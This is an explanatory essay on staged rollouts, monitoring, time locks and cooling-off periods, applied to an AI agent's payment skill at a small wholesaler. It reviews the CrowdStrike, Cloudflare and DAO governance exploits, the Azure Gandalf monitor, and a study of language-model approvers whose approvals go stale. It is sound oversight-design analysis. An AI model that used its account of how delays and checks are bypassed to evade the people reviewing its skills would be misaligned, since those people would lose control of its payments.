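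AWS allows shorter waits for urgent fixes, but only after very experienced engineers have reviewed the change and its urgency, and the team must then watch the rollout. Because a shorter wait means extra work for the team, teams have little reason to call an ordinary change urgent.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company did not stage the release of small files describing suspicious behaviour for the program to look for.

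At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files, and Windows machines that received it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

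CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule that the company introduced in February. The rule type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

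CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule both by hand and automatically. But all 12 automated test cases had the wildcard in the last field, and the program that checked new files was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available. The company also relied on the record of four earlier rules of the same type, which had worked well since March and April. Those rules had run on real machines for months, but none of them used the 21st field, so that use did not test for this fault.

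Even a short first stage would have exposed the fault, because a machine with the new file crashed at the next relevant system event. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the machines that eventually received it, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Sending it to its own staff first would have spared customers.

Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. The others needed repairs, and Microsoft published manual instructions and scripts for these. The number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

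CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and made the program check that a value exists before reading it. The company now releases new rules to successively larger groups, waiting and monitoring after each step, and customers can decide when and where to accept them.

The company describes the file as configuration data, not code. A skill is also mostly text, and an organisation could easily make the same distinction. It could test each new version of its agent on a few employees but let the skills the agent writes go live everywhere at once.

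### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large number of websites, had a similar gap. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. Every five minutes, a query to the database produced a file that helped Cloudflare's software recognise bots. The change made the query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the 200-entry limit of the software that read it. That software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

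Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but each new file went to every machine. The gradual change made the fault harder to find because, while only part of the database had the new permissions, good and bad files alternated. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack. The errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours later, although Cloudflare later put the outage at two hours and ten minutes.

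The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent security fix. Cloudflare was gradually increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that applies changes to all servers within seconds. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

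Starting with a small group limits the harm while people work out what is wrong. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes, but the change had reached all its servers two minutes earlier. If engineers had first turned the tool off on 1% of servers, and traffic was spread evenly, the same 25-minute incident would have affected about 0.28% of traffic.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released new software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, but sent configuration changes everywhere at once, even though they rarely need that speed. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Its software also keeps using the last working file if it can't read a new one. In one of its systems, non-paying customers get changes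 first, which makes commercial sense, although they did not volunteer for the risk.

An outage in February 2026 provides a rare direct comparison between waiting and use. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program that was supposed to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. Because of a bug, it requested the full list of customers' blocks and started deleting all of them. The code had passed review and was merged into the shared code base on 5 February, but it didn't go live until 20 February. Nobody found the bug in the almost 15 days between, but nobody had been assigned to look for it, so this wasn't a failed review period.

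The program started running ten minutes after the release. Cloudflare's engineers noticed failures 17 minutes later and stopped it after 50 minutes. Because it deleted blocks one after another, only about 1,100 of the 4,306 were gone by then. Restoring them took more than four hours, partly because the program had also deleted the settings attached to about 300 of them. (Tuber and Trumic give a total of six hours and seven minutes, but the times in their timeline are five hours and seven minutes apart.) Real use revealed the bug quickly but harmed customers. A trial on a realistic copy of the data, at any time in those 15 days, could have revealed it without that harm.

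### How much monitoring catches

Accounts of outages cover only the failures that got through. The best figures on failures that monitoring stopped come from *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which measured a system that decides whether each rollout on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, may continue. The system collects crashes, failed requests and performance data from all of Azure and looks for unusual increases. It then has to work out which of more than 300 daily rollouts is responsible. An update is treated as a possible cause if faults appear after it on the machines that received it. Faults that began before the update make it a less likely cause. If the damage is serious enough, the system stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the team.

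In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its stops that were justified, was 92.4%. Its reported recall, the share of bad rollouts that it stopped, was 100%. Recall here counts only bad rollouts that caused high-severity outages, so smaller faults may have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% over more than 1,200 deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alerts, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It caught 37 of 39 bad deployments, so its recall was about 95%. The reported 99.8% is close to the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing (1,198 of 1,200), which would be high even for a poor monitor because most deployments had no fault to miss. Still, 95% is far better than any detection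 rate for human readers in the studies of code review.

Gandalf makes a first decision in about five minutes, using data from an hour before and after each update. A slower analysis covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours. Those are only processing times, and neither analysis can detect a fault before it has visible effects. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour, but one update would have passed a one-hour wait because its new driver conflicted with old firmware on some network hardware and crashed machines 24 to 72 hours later.

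The system also relied on developers, who could give more weight to errors that usually indicate a bug and less to harmless ones. When Li and colleagues removed the weights that developers had set for new kinds of fault, recall fell by 73%. Somebody at the wholesaler's would also have to decide that a written-off balance of £700 is a warning sign, since an ordinary error monitor would not flag it.

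People could also overrule Gandalf. In one case, it stopped an update in the first customer-like environment, but the team replied that the failures had nothing to do with their change, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, which gave the team another chance to act on the fault. This time they investigated and found that their change was to blame.

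Gandalf cut rollout times by more than half, largely because teams no longer had to clear suspicious alerts by email. Better monitoring therefore made a shorter delay possible. Most of the people who evaluated Gandalf worked for Microsoft. They also had no similar part of Azure without Gandalf to compare it with, so Azure's other safeguards may explain some of the improvement.

Newer systems rely more on direct comparison. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a system that compares machines running a new version with a control group running the old one, and tracks the precision and recall of each check. The control group helps because a network failure or heavy Monday traffic affects both groups alike.

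*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) deals with memory leaks, in which a program slowly uses up a device's memory until it fails. A device that joined the test an hour ago may be fine only because it hasn't had time to fail. The paper's method accounts for this delay and lets engineers check the results continuously without the excess false alarms that repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test would produce. In a real test, it detected extra failures almost immediately, but half of the devices had the new version, so the speed came partly from exposing a lot of people to the fault.

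### Counting uses instead of hours

An hour of monitoring may cover a million uses or none, and the number of uses determines the chance of seeing a fault. If a fault shows in a share p of uses, independently each time, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p

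If a fault occurs in one use in 10,000, a limited rollout needs about 30,000 uses (29,956 exactly) to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. How long that takes depends on how often the system is used.

| Fault shows in | Uses for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 50 uses a week | Time at 100 uses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 10 | about 30 | 4 days | under a second |
| 1 use in 100 | about 300 | 6 weeks | 3 seconds |
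| 1 use in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 14 months | 30 seconds |
| 1 use in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 11½ years | 5 minutes |

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a run of uses without a failure. For 50 uses, setting (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, so a skill that fails about 6% of the time would still get through all 50 without a failure one time in 20. AWS's example of 100 requests is also a low threshold because it could miss a fault that affects 3% of requests, though a busy service will handle far more than 100 in the hour.

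If one in 200 of the wholesaler's payments would expose the 1% rule, as assumed earlier, the firm needs about 600 payments for a 95% chance of meeting one that does. At 150 payments a month, that takes four months, and a one-week trial has only a 16% chance. If the firm cautiously used the new skill on one payment in ten, it would need more than three years. A software company that gave the same skill to 100 customers of this size would reach 600 payments in less than two days. The same arithmetic applies to rare behaviours in a new AI model, so a few people using it for a day can easily miss them.

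The calculation is valid only if the trial resembles later use. CrowdStrike's earlier rules could have run for another year without using the 21st field, and 30,000 payments on invoices below £900 would not show how the 1% rule affects an invoice for £80,000. A person or program must also recognise the fault when it happens.

### Formatting reports and sending money

A staged rollout finds faults by letting them affect someone, so it suits faults that are easy to notice and reverse. If a new skill formats the wholesaler's monthly reports, for example, one employee could use it for the first 20 reports while colleagues keep the old method. If a column is missing, the employee will probably notice and can produce the report again in a minute. Holding the skill back for a week would only postpone this discovery.

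If a skill that pays suppliers sends money to the wrong account, the payment goes through like any other, so an alarm for failed payments doesn't go off. The firm may learn of the mistake only when the supplier complains weeks later, and by then the money may be gone. If the skill sends £5,000 to the wrong account once in 10,000 payments, the firm can discover this through real use only by losing £5,000 at least once.

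The firm could limit the first stage to payments under £100. That caps each loss, but it also hides any fault that affects only large payments. Amazon's pipeline starts in a quiet region, which can hide faults in a similar way, so it goes to a busy region next, where mistakes do more harm. With payments, the equivalent step would be to allow large ones, and the possible losses might be too high.

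A safer first stage is to let the skill prepare payments without sending them. The accountant continues to pay suppliers as before, and a simple program lists every difference between the two sets of payments. This tests the skill on real cases without its mistakes losing money, and because the accountant decides first, the agent's answer can't influence the decision. The firm still has to look into the differences, some of which will be the accountant's mistakes. Once a few hundred payments have matched, including some large ones, the skill could start sending small payments by itself, with a person still approving the rest.

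## Time locks on changes to blockchain systems

A time lock makes an approved change to a shared program wait for a fixed period before it can run. The program sits on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep in common, and it holds and moves money by rules that anyone can read. Time locks are an especially clear example of a built-in delay because the software enforces the wait, so a manager can't shorten it, and the pending change is public, so anyone can examine it before it takes effect.

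### From vote to execution

Many of these programs belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tradable tokens. A member with enough tokens submits a proposal containing a written description and the code that would run. If the members approve it, the code waits in the time lock before it runs. At Compound, a lending service, the process took two days of review, three of voting and two in the time lock, according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance passes proposal to fix COMP distribution bug*. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) list time locks for 18 projects in *SoK*, and 12 of them have the same two-day delay as Compound.

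According to *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026), a time lock is meant to let all users "react and prepare accordingly". They can campaign against the change or withdraw their money before it takes effect. They don't need anyone's agreement to withdraw, but the withdrawal must finish before the time lock ends. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) gives the example of a trading network that delays upgrades by at least 48 hours, so a forced withdrawal there must take effect within 48 hours.

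In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues examined 129 networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain to make transactions cheaper. About 86% allowed instant upgrades, which gave users no time to leave before a change took effect.

### Beanstalk's day in public

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, which ran a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, one would donate $250,000 to Ukrainian relief, and the other would drain the project's funds. An emergency rule let a proposal run once it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

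The attacker got those votes with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. At about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, the attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion, gained a two-thirds majority and ran the proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The developers' statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), puts the loss at about $77 million but leaves out assets in Beanstalk's own currency, which probably explains most of the difference.

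The proposals had been public for about a day. The team had reportedly looked at them and judged them harmless, partly because some of the code the proposals would run was not yet in place. The team also could not have seen the attack coming from the vote count, because the attacker held a majority only during a single transaction. DSHR's Blog (2023) quotes a report by Corin Faife that community members had warned the founders about governance attacks months earlier and that the founders had dismissed the concern.

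Beanstalk required a wait before a proposal could be approved, but none between approval and execution. A two-day time lock after the vote would have let everyone see that a proposal had suddenly won with votes obtained using $1 billion in borrowed funds, and would have given users time to withdraw their money.

Beanstalk later handed the final step to a group of people who jointly hold the necessary keys. According to Goverland, they have to carry out the result of a vote unless a flash loan or another attack has compromised it. The group therefore now checks the vote again just before the change takes effect.

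### Tornado Cash and the routine upgrade

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the service's token holders approved an upgrade on 20 May 2023 that was supposedly the same as one they had passed before. The code that ran was different from what they believed they had approved, and it gave an attacker control of the voting system.

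A longer delay might not have helped unless the approval had applied only to the change's exact content, including everything it would load when it ran.

The attacker then proposed to hand control back, and the members voted for this on 26 May. By then, the attacker had taken more than $1 million, according to Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023).

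Voters who rely on proposal descriptions are usually badly informed, even when nobody is attacking. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, used software to compare the descriptions and code of 25,051 proposals. About 90% of the proposals lacked a complete and consistent account of their code, and about two-thirds didn't describe it at all.

### Compound's delayed repair

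Compound rewarded its lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP. In September 2021, Tyler Loewen proposed a new way of dividing the rewards in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*. Loewen thanked several people for finding bugs and reviewing the code, and reported that the changes had run on a test network for nearly a month without trouble. Members approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to 0.

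The change took effect on 29 September with a fault that a month of testing and a week of formal process had missed. The fault let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. About $80 million was at risk that night, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

The same process then delayed the repair. Within hours, a member called Arr00 had submitted a stopgap to switch off the rewards, but Blockworks reported that any fix would take at least seven days. Two weeks after the fault appeared, users had returned about 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, and about 200,000 were still outstanding, according to Compound (2021).

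But the wait also prevented a bad repair. Members approved the stopgap by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken several other programs that claimed COMP for their users. A better repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change.

Compound needed a way to stop the payments immediately while the new code waited. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) recommends combining a delay with an emergency stop for bridges, which move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. The delay would be compulsory for privileged changes, such as a new owner taking control, and somebody could use the stop during it. The paper catalogues 72 hacks. In four of the seven with known timing, the money left within an hour of a privileged change, and an alert alone would come too late in such cases.

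They would also limit how much money can leave in a given period. The most an attacker can take is then

loss ≤ initial allowance + refill rate × time until the stop

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, the loss is at most about $1.04 million. This holds only if the attacker can't remove the limit or the stop.

An emergency stop is safer than an exemption for urgent fixes, because it can't put new code into use. The wholesaler could likewise let anyone in the office switch off the "match-payments" skill at once, but make a repaired version wait like any other change. Meanwhile, somebody would match the payments by hand, which is tedious but loses no money. A monthly limit on write-offs would cap the damage from an unnoticed fault.

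### When somebody objected in time

The delay has sometimes helped opponents stop an approved change. On 28 July 2024, Compound's members approved a transfer of 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, to an investment controlled by a group called the Golden Boys. Critics objected that a few people had bought enough tokens to swing the vote. Before the transfer could run, the group's leader agreed to withdraw it in return for a proposed product that would pay token holders a share of new reserves (The Block, *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote*, 2024). The two-day delay gave the opponents time to bargain, but they had to offer something in exchange for the cancellation.

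Feichtinger and colleagues describe other rescues. In July 2022, somebody warned the team behind Yam Finance about a proposal whose text hid an attempt to take over the project's $3.1 million treasury, and the team cancelled it. In September 2021, developers at Venus cancelled a takeover proposal that had already won the vote. Both rescues depended on people with special power to cancel proposals, who could also have blocked legitimate ones.

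The Build Finance case shows how much the defense against a hostile proposal depends on someone noticing it. On 9 February 2022, members spotted such a proposal, urged one another in a chat group to vote against it, and defeated it. The attacker tried again the next day from a different account. Nobody noticed, and the attacker took about $470,000.

At Synthetify, the attacker first tested whether anyone was reviewing proposals. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, each open to votes for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker learned from this that it was safe to go ahead, and submitted a proposal that passed unopposed and emptied the treasury.

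Ma and colleagues counted 13 governance attacks, of which ten succeeded and three were blocked. They list Venus as a success, but Feichtinger and colleagues report that the developers cancelled it, so the correct count may be nine successes and four blocked attacks. Either count may overstate the success rate, because rejected proposals often get less news coverage than thefts. Neither study compares outcomes by the length of the delay, so they can't show whether a four-day delay would have stopped more attacks than a two-day one.

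### The verifier's dilemma

Low attention is normal in these organisations. In the projects that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote. Luu and colleagues described one reason in 2015, when they wrote about the computers that check transactions on a blockchain. Checking costs effort, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they did it themselves. They called this the verifier's dilemma. A person who cares only about their own return will check a change only if

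chance of finding a fault × reward for finding it > cost of checking

Suppose a token holder needs three hours to read a proposal properly and values that time at $300. One proposal in 200 has a fault that the holder would find and that would otherwise wipe out their $10,000 of tokens. Reading is worth $10,000 ÷ 200, or $50, to the holder, so they don't read. If 1,000 people are in this position, a single reading would be worth $50,000 to the group, but none of them has a reason to do it.

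Someone with $100,000 at stake can expect to gain $500 by reading a proposed change, enough to make it worthwhile. If they think there is a 50% chance that someone else will catch the fault, the expected gain falls to $250 and reading is no longer worthwhile. The length of the wait doesn't affect this calculation, so extending a time lock from two days to 20 gives people more time to read the change but hardly increases their incentive to do so.

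A blockchain operator interviewed in *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) described the same problem. On some blockchains, an operator earns at most $100 a week but needs $3,000 to make a living. If operators divided their time in proportion to pay, such a network would get at most 80 minutes of a 40-hour week for everything, including upgrades. Another operator, though, reported reviewing the code about 90% of the time.

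The wholesaler has an easier problem, because one firm both pays for the reading and benefits from it. In the earlier invented figures, one skill in 20 has a fault that costs the firm £1,400, and a reader spots 40% of faults. A ten-minute reading is worth £28 on average (0.05 × 0.4 × £1,400), far more than the firm pays for ten minutes of an employee's time. But the employee doesn't receive the £28, so the firm has to make reading part of the job and allow time for it.

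### Bounties, auditors and automatic checks

A bounty raises the reward for reading proposals. If the DAO in the example paid $100,000 for a serious fault, reading a proposal would be worth an extra $500, which covers the $300 cost. But if ten equally good readers compete and only the first gets paid, each can expect an average of only $50. Bounty programs have still led researchers to important faults. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* credits an outside researcher with reporting one, in a widely used time-lock program, through the bounty platform Immunefi. A bounty is less likely to persuade someone who could steal the money, since few projects could match the $76 million that Beanstalk's attacker made.

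Paid auditors earn their fee whether or not they find anything, which removes the dilemma, but their audits may not cover the relevant code or risks. Beanstalk's developers announced a completed audit on 2 April 2022, 15 days before the attack. The auditor later said that the exploited code differed from the code it had audited, and the developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Feichtinger and colleagues also found that audits concentrate on programming errors and rarely consider how someone might buy votes or mislead voters.

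Automatic checks reduce the work of inspecting proposals. The software that Ma and colleagues built flagged all 13 attacks, but it also flagged about 90% of all proposals. A program that flagged 90% at random would catch all 13 attacks about a quarter of the time (0.9^13). The software's flags would become useful if DAOs refused proposals without a complete description, because a mismatch would then be unusual.

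### Approvals that go stale

Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the change takes effect. In August 2026, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik studied this in *Approved Too Late*, using five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running. In each, a controller proposes an action and a language model approves or rejects it while the system keeps changing.

Shraga and colleagues used a fixed rule to judge whether each proposed action was acceptable, then applied the rule again to the same action under the conditions recorded up to ten steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for between 5.3% and 48.4% of actions, depending on the system. These figures include rejected actions that had become acceptable. The table shows the more worrying cases, in which a correctly approved action was no longer acceptable eight steps later.

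| Simulated system | Approvals no longer valid | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network of small wireless devices | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloud computing resources | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition under changing load | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Distribution of jobs among computers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A longer delay clearly raised the share of changed verdicts in only one system, the marketplace, where it went from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the wireless network and the cloud system, the share was already near 48% after one step and barely changed after that. In the other two systems, it stayed roughly level. So shortening a delay may not help much if conditions change very quickly.

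The proposed remedy estimates how long each approval will stay valid:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose a wireless network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6%, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. After that, the system discards the approval and uses a safe alternative. A sudden jump in losses can still exceed the limit before the approval expires.

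Discarding approvals can hurt performance, an effect that Shraga and colleagues measured only in the wireless network. With the remedy, the network performed as well as with no check at all, scoring −960 on a scale where higher is better. A simpler rule, which discarded every approval after a fixed age, scored −1,200. They did not test the remedy on real approvals from a language model. The remedy also needs a condition that can be expressed as a number.

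For a skill, a second check at activation can be simpler. Suppose a reviewer accepts the 1% rule in "match-payments" on Tuesday because none of the firm's invoices is above £900. On Thursday, the firm gains a customer whose invoices run to £80,000. By the following Tuesday the file hasn't changed, so a comparison of hashes finds no difference, but the reason for the approval no longer holds. If the reviewer had recorded the condition "invoices up to £900" with the approval, a program could test it against the current invoices just before activation and leave the skill off if the test failed.

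The firm could also let the reviewer read the skill at any time during the week but approve it only on the last day, which leaves almost no time for the approval to become outdated. A DAO can't do this, because its users need time after the vote to withdraw their money. It needs a separate check at the end, like the one Beanstalk's key-holders now make. Neither arrangement covers a customer who arrives the day after activation. To cover that case, the condition has to be tested each time the agent uses the skill.

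## Cooling-off rules in sales, gun purchases, investment and banking

Cooling-off rules give people time to change their minds about a purchase or another serious step. A buyer can reconsider after the salesman has gone, without needing expertise or having anyone examine the contract. Some rules let the buyer cancel after the deal, which helps only buyers who use that right. Others require a wait before the deal takes effect, which delays every buyer, including those who have never heard of the rule.

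While drafting the Truth in Lending Act, the US Congress replaced a waiting period before signing with a right to cancel afterward. Sovern recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that the House of Representatives voted in 1968 to make lenders disclose the terms of certain loans secured by the borrower's home at least three days before the deal. The final act let borrowers sign at once and gave them three business days to back out. The official report on the change gives no reason for it.

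### How seldom buyers cancel

The best-known American cancellation right comes from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that requires sellers to tell customers they can cancel a door-to-door sale of more than $25 within three business days. Its supporters in 1971 had in mind encyclopedia salesmen who stayed in a customer's living room until someone signed. According to the FTC's guide for consumers, the rule also covers some sales in other places, such as workplaces and hotel rooms.

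To learn how often buyers use their right to cancel, the law professor Sovern had research assistants telephone 1,875 businesses in 2010 that probably had to offer it. Only 200 agreed to answer questions: 175 home improvement contractors and 25 gyms. Pure door-to-door sellers had become too rare to survey. Of the 155 businesses that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said that no buyer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

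Two surveys for the FTC in 1981 suggested that few buyers used the cooling-off rule to cancel. One questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something covered by the rule in the previous year, and none had used it to cancel. In the other, estimates from 100 direct-sales executives put cancellations within three days at 0.3% of contracts overall.

The right may be useful even though few buyers use it. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% of the buyers were very satisfied, and only seven people had been unhappy before their goods arrived. The businesses that agreed to answer Sovern's questions were probably more conscientious than those that refused, so their customers may have had less to regret. The right might also improve sellers' behaviour. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that businesses may be offering better deals because buyers can back out, though in his earlier article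 he doubted that anything so rarely used would deter a dishonest seller. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about the right's cost said it had cost them nothing or very little.

### Why people keep what they have signed

Sovern explains the low numbers mostly through psychology. People value a thing more once they think of it as theirs. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. People also tend to ignore evidence that they have made a bad decision, and they overestimate how likely they are to go back and cancel. So a right to cancel may lead people to sign things they would otherwise have refused. Nearly a third of the sellers thought the right made customers more willing to buy.

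In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports similar results from an Australian study. Customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better, and about 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. In a fuller version of the article, published by Consumer Action, Harrison also recalls research on families who had signed a large contract for poor educational software. They had ten days to cancel but hardly ever did, so a few more days would probably not have helped many of Sovern's buyers.

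Spoken reminders seem to make buyers somewhat more likely to use their right to cancel. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some sellers clearly believed that mentioning it mattered, and one said they kept quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

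Most buyers also learned nothing new before their time to cancel ran out. In the 1981 survey, 82% received the goods after the three days had passed. Sovern notes that shops took back goods worth almost 9% of their sales in 2012. He warns against reading much into the comparison, since that figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud, but a shopper who tries on a coat at home can find a reason to return it. A user waiting for a new skill is more like the door-to-door buyer, because the user can't see how the skill performs until the delay ends.

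Some campaigners wanted sales in the buyer's home to be binding only once the buyer confirmed them in writing, as a model law from the National Consumer Law Center proposed. The expiry rule for a built-in delay likewise treats silence as refusal. Under the FTC's rule, by contrast, the sale stands unless the buyer cancels it.

### Waiting for a handgun

A handgun waiting period delays delivery, typically by two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in American states' waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years.

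In an invented example, gun homicides fall from 6.0 to 5.4 per 100,000 adults in a state that introduces a wait, while they rise from 5.0 to 5.4 in the other states. The estimated effect of the wait is then

(5.4 ÷ 6.0) ÷ (5.4 ÷ 5.0) − 1 = 0.90 ÷ 1.08 − 1 = −17%

This assumes that, without the law, the first state's rate would have risen by 8% as it did elsewhere. The actual analysis also adjusted for differences in income, poverty, alcohol consumption, age and several other factors.

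Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7–11%. The homicide result held in every version of the analysis, but the suicide result did not hold once they accounted for each state's own long-term trend.

States may pass gun laws because violence is already changing, which would distort the comparison, so Luca and colleagues also tested a wait that states had not chosen. From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer and allowed five days for it. This imposed a waiting period on 19 states that would not otherwise have had one. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly in either test, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched to other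 weapons.

The Brady waiting period was meant to give police time to check the buyer's background, so it was not purely a cooling-off period. Luca and colleagues used statistics to separate the effect of the wait from that of the background check. But in some states both took effect at the same time, and the estimated effect of the check depended on how the researchers set up the analysis, so part of the 17% reduction may be due to the check.

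In November 1998, an instant background check on gun buyers replaced the five-day one, and many states then dropped the wait because the police no longer needed the time. If the wait had also been giving buyers' anger or despair time to pass, those states gave up that benefit without considering it. A firm could easily do the same with an agent's skills. Suppose it delays each new skill by three days so that an employee can read it, and later replaces the employee with a program that takes two seconds. The delay will then seem unnecessary, even if users have been withdrawing some of their worse ideas during the wait.

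### How strong the gun evidence is

In January 2026, the research organisation RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review *The Science of Gun Policy*, which draws on 207 studies (RAND, 2026). RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides (Napoletano, 2026, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*). None of these findings received the top rating, "supportive". The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Luca and colleagues' main finding, on gun homicides, therefore has weaker support from the wider research than their paper alone suggests.

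Findings from other studies are more consistent for suicide than for homicide. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a study by Edwards and colleagues used changes in state law from 1990 to 2013 and found substantially fewer gun suicides, no rise in suicides by other means, and no effect on homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), which covers deaths from 1979 to 2019, found that the effects of individual gun policies were generally small and uncertain.

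Estimates of the effect on suicide also vary. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that Arnold and Priestley (2025) found waits reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) estimates a 12% reduction in gun suicides and finds no sign that people turned to other methods. Its estimate of a 37% reduction among white people is hard to reconcile with 12% overall, since white people account for most American gun suicides. The paper is preliminary, and these details may change.

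The usual explanation for why purchase delays reduce suicides, that the impulse fades before the gun arrives, is plausible, but the evidence on age is contradictory. If impulsiveness matters most, the effect might be largest among the young. NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* describes work by Donohue, Cai and Ravi that fits this, with a trend line for the change in suicides that runs from about −8% at age 20 to about +3% at age 90. Hadah and colleagues instead found a fall of 40% among people over 55, much more than in the population as a whole. Both patterns can't be right unless differences in the years or methods explain them.

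Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Closer to the border, a gun was still easy to get. Users can get around a delay on an agent's extensions too. A user who has to wait until tomorrow for a payment skill can tell the agent to make this one payment now, or make it by hand. The delay keeps a hasty decision from becoming a standing rule, but it doesn't stop the user from acting on the decision once.

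### New banking tokens, risky investments and unknown apps

Some governments and companies make people wait between gaining a capability and using it. Singapore imposes a wait after a bank customer sets up a new token, the app or device that confirms the customer's identity to the bank. The UK makes first-time buyers of high-risk investments wait 24 hours. Google has announced a wait before people can install Android apps from developers it has not verified.

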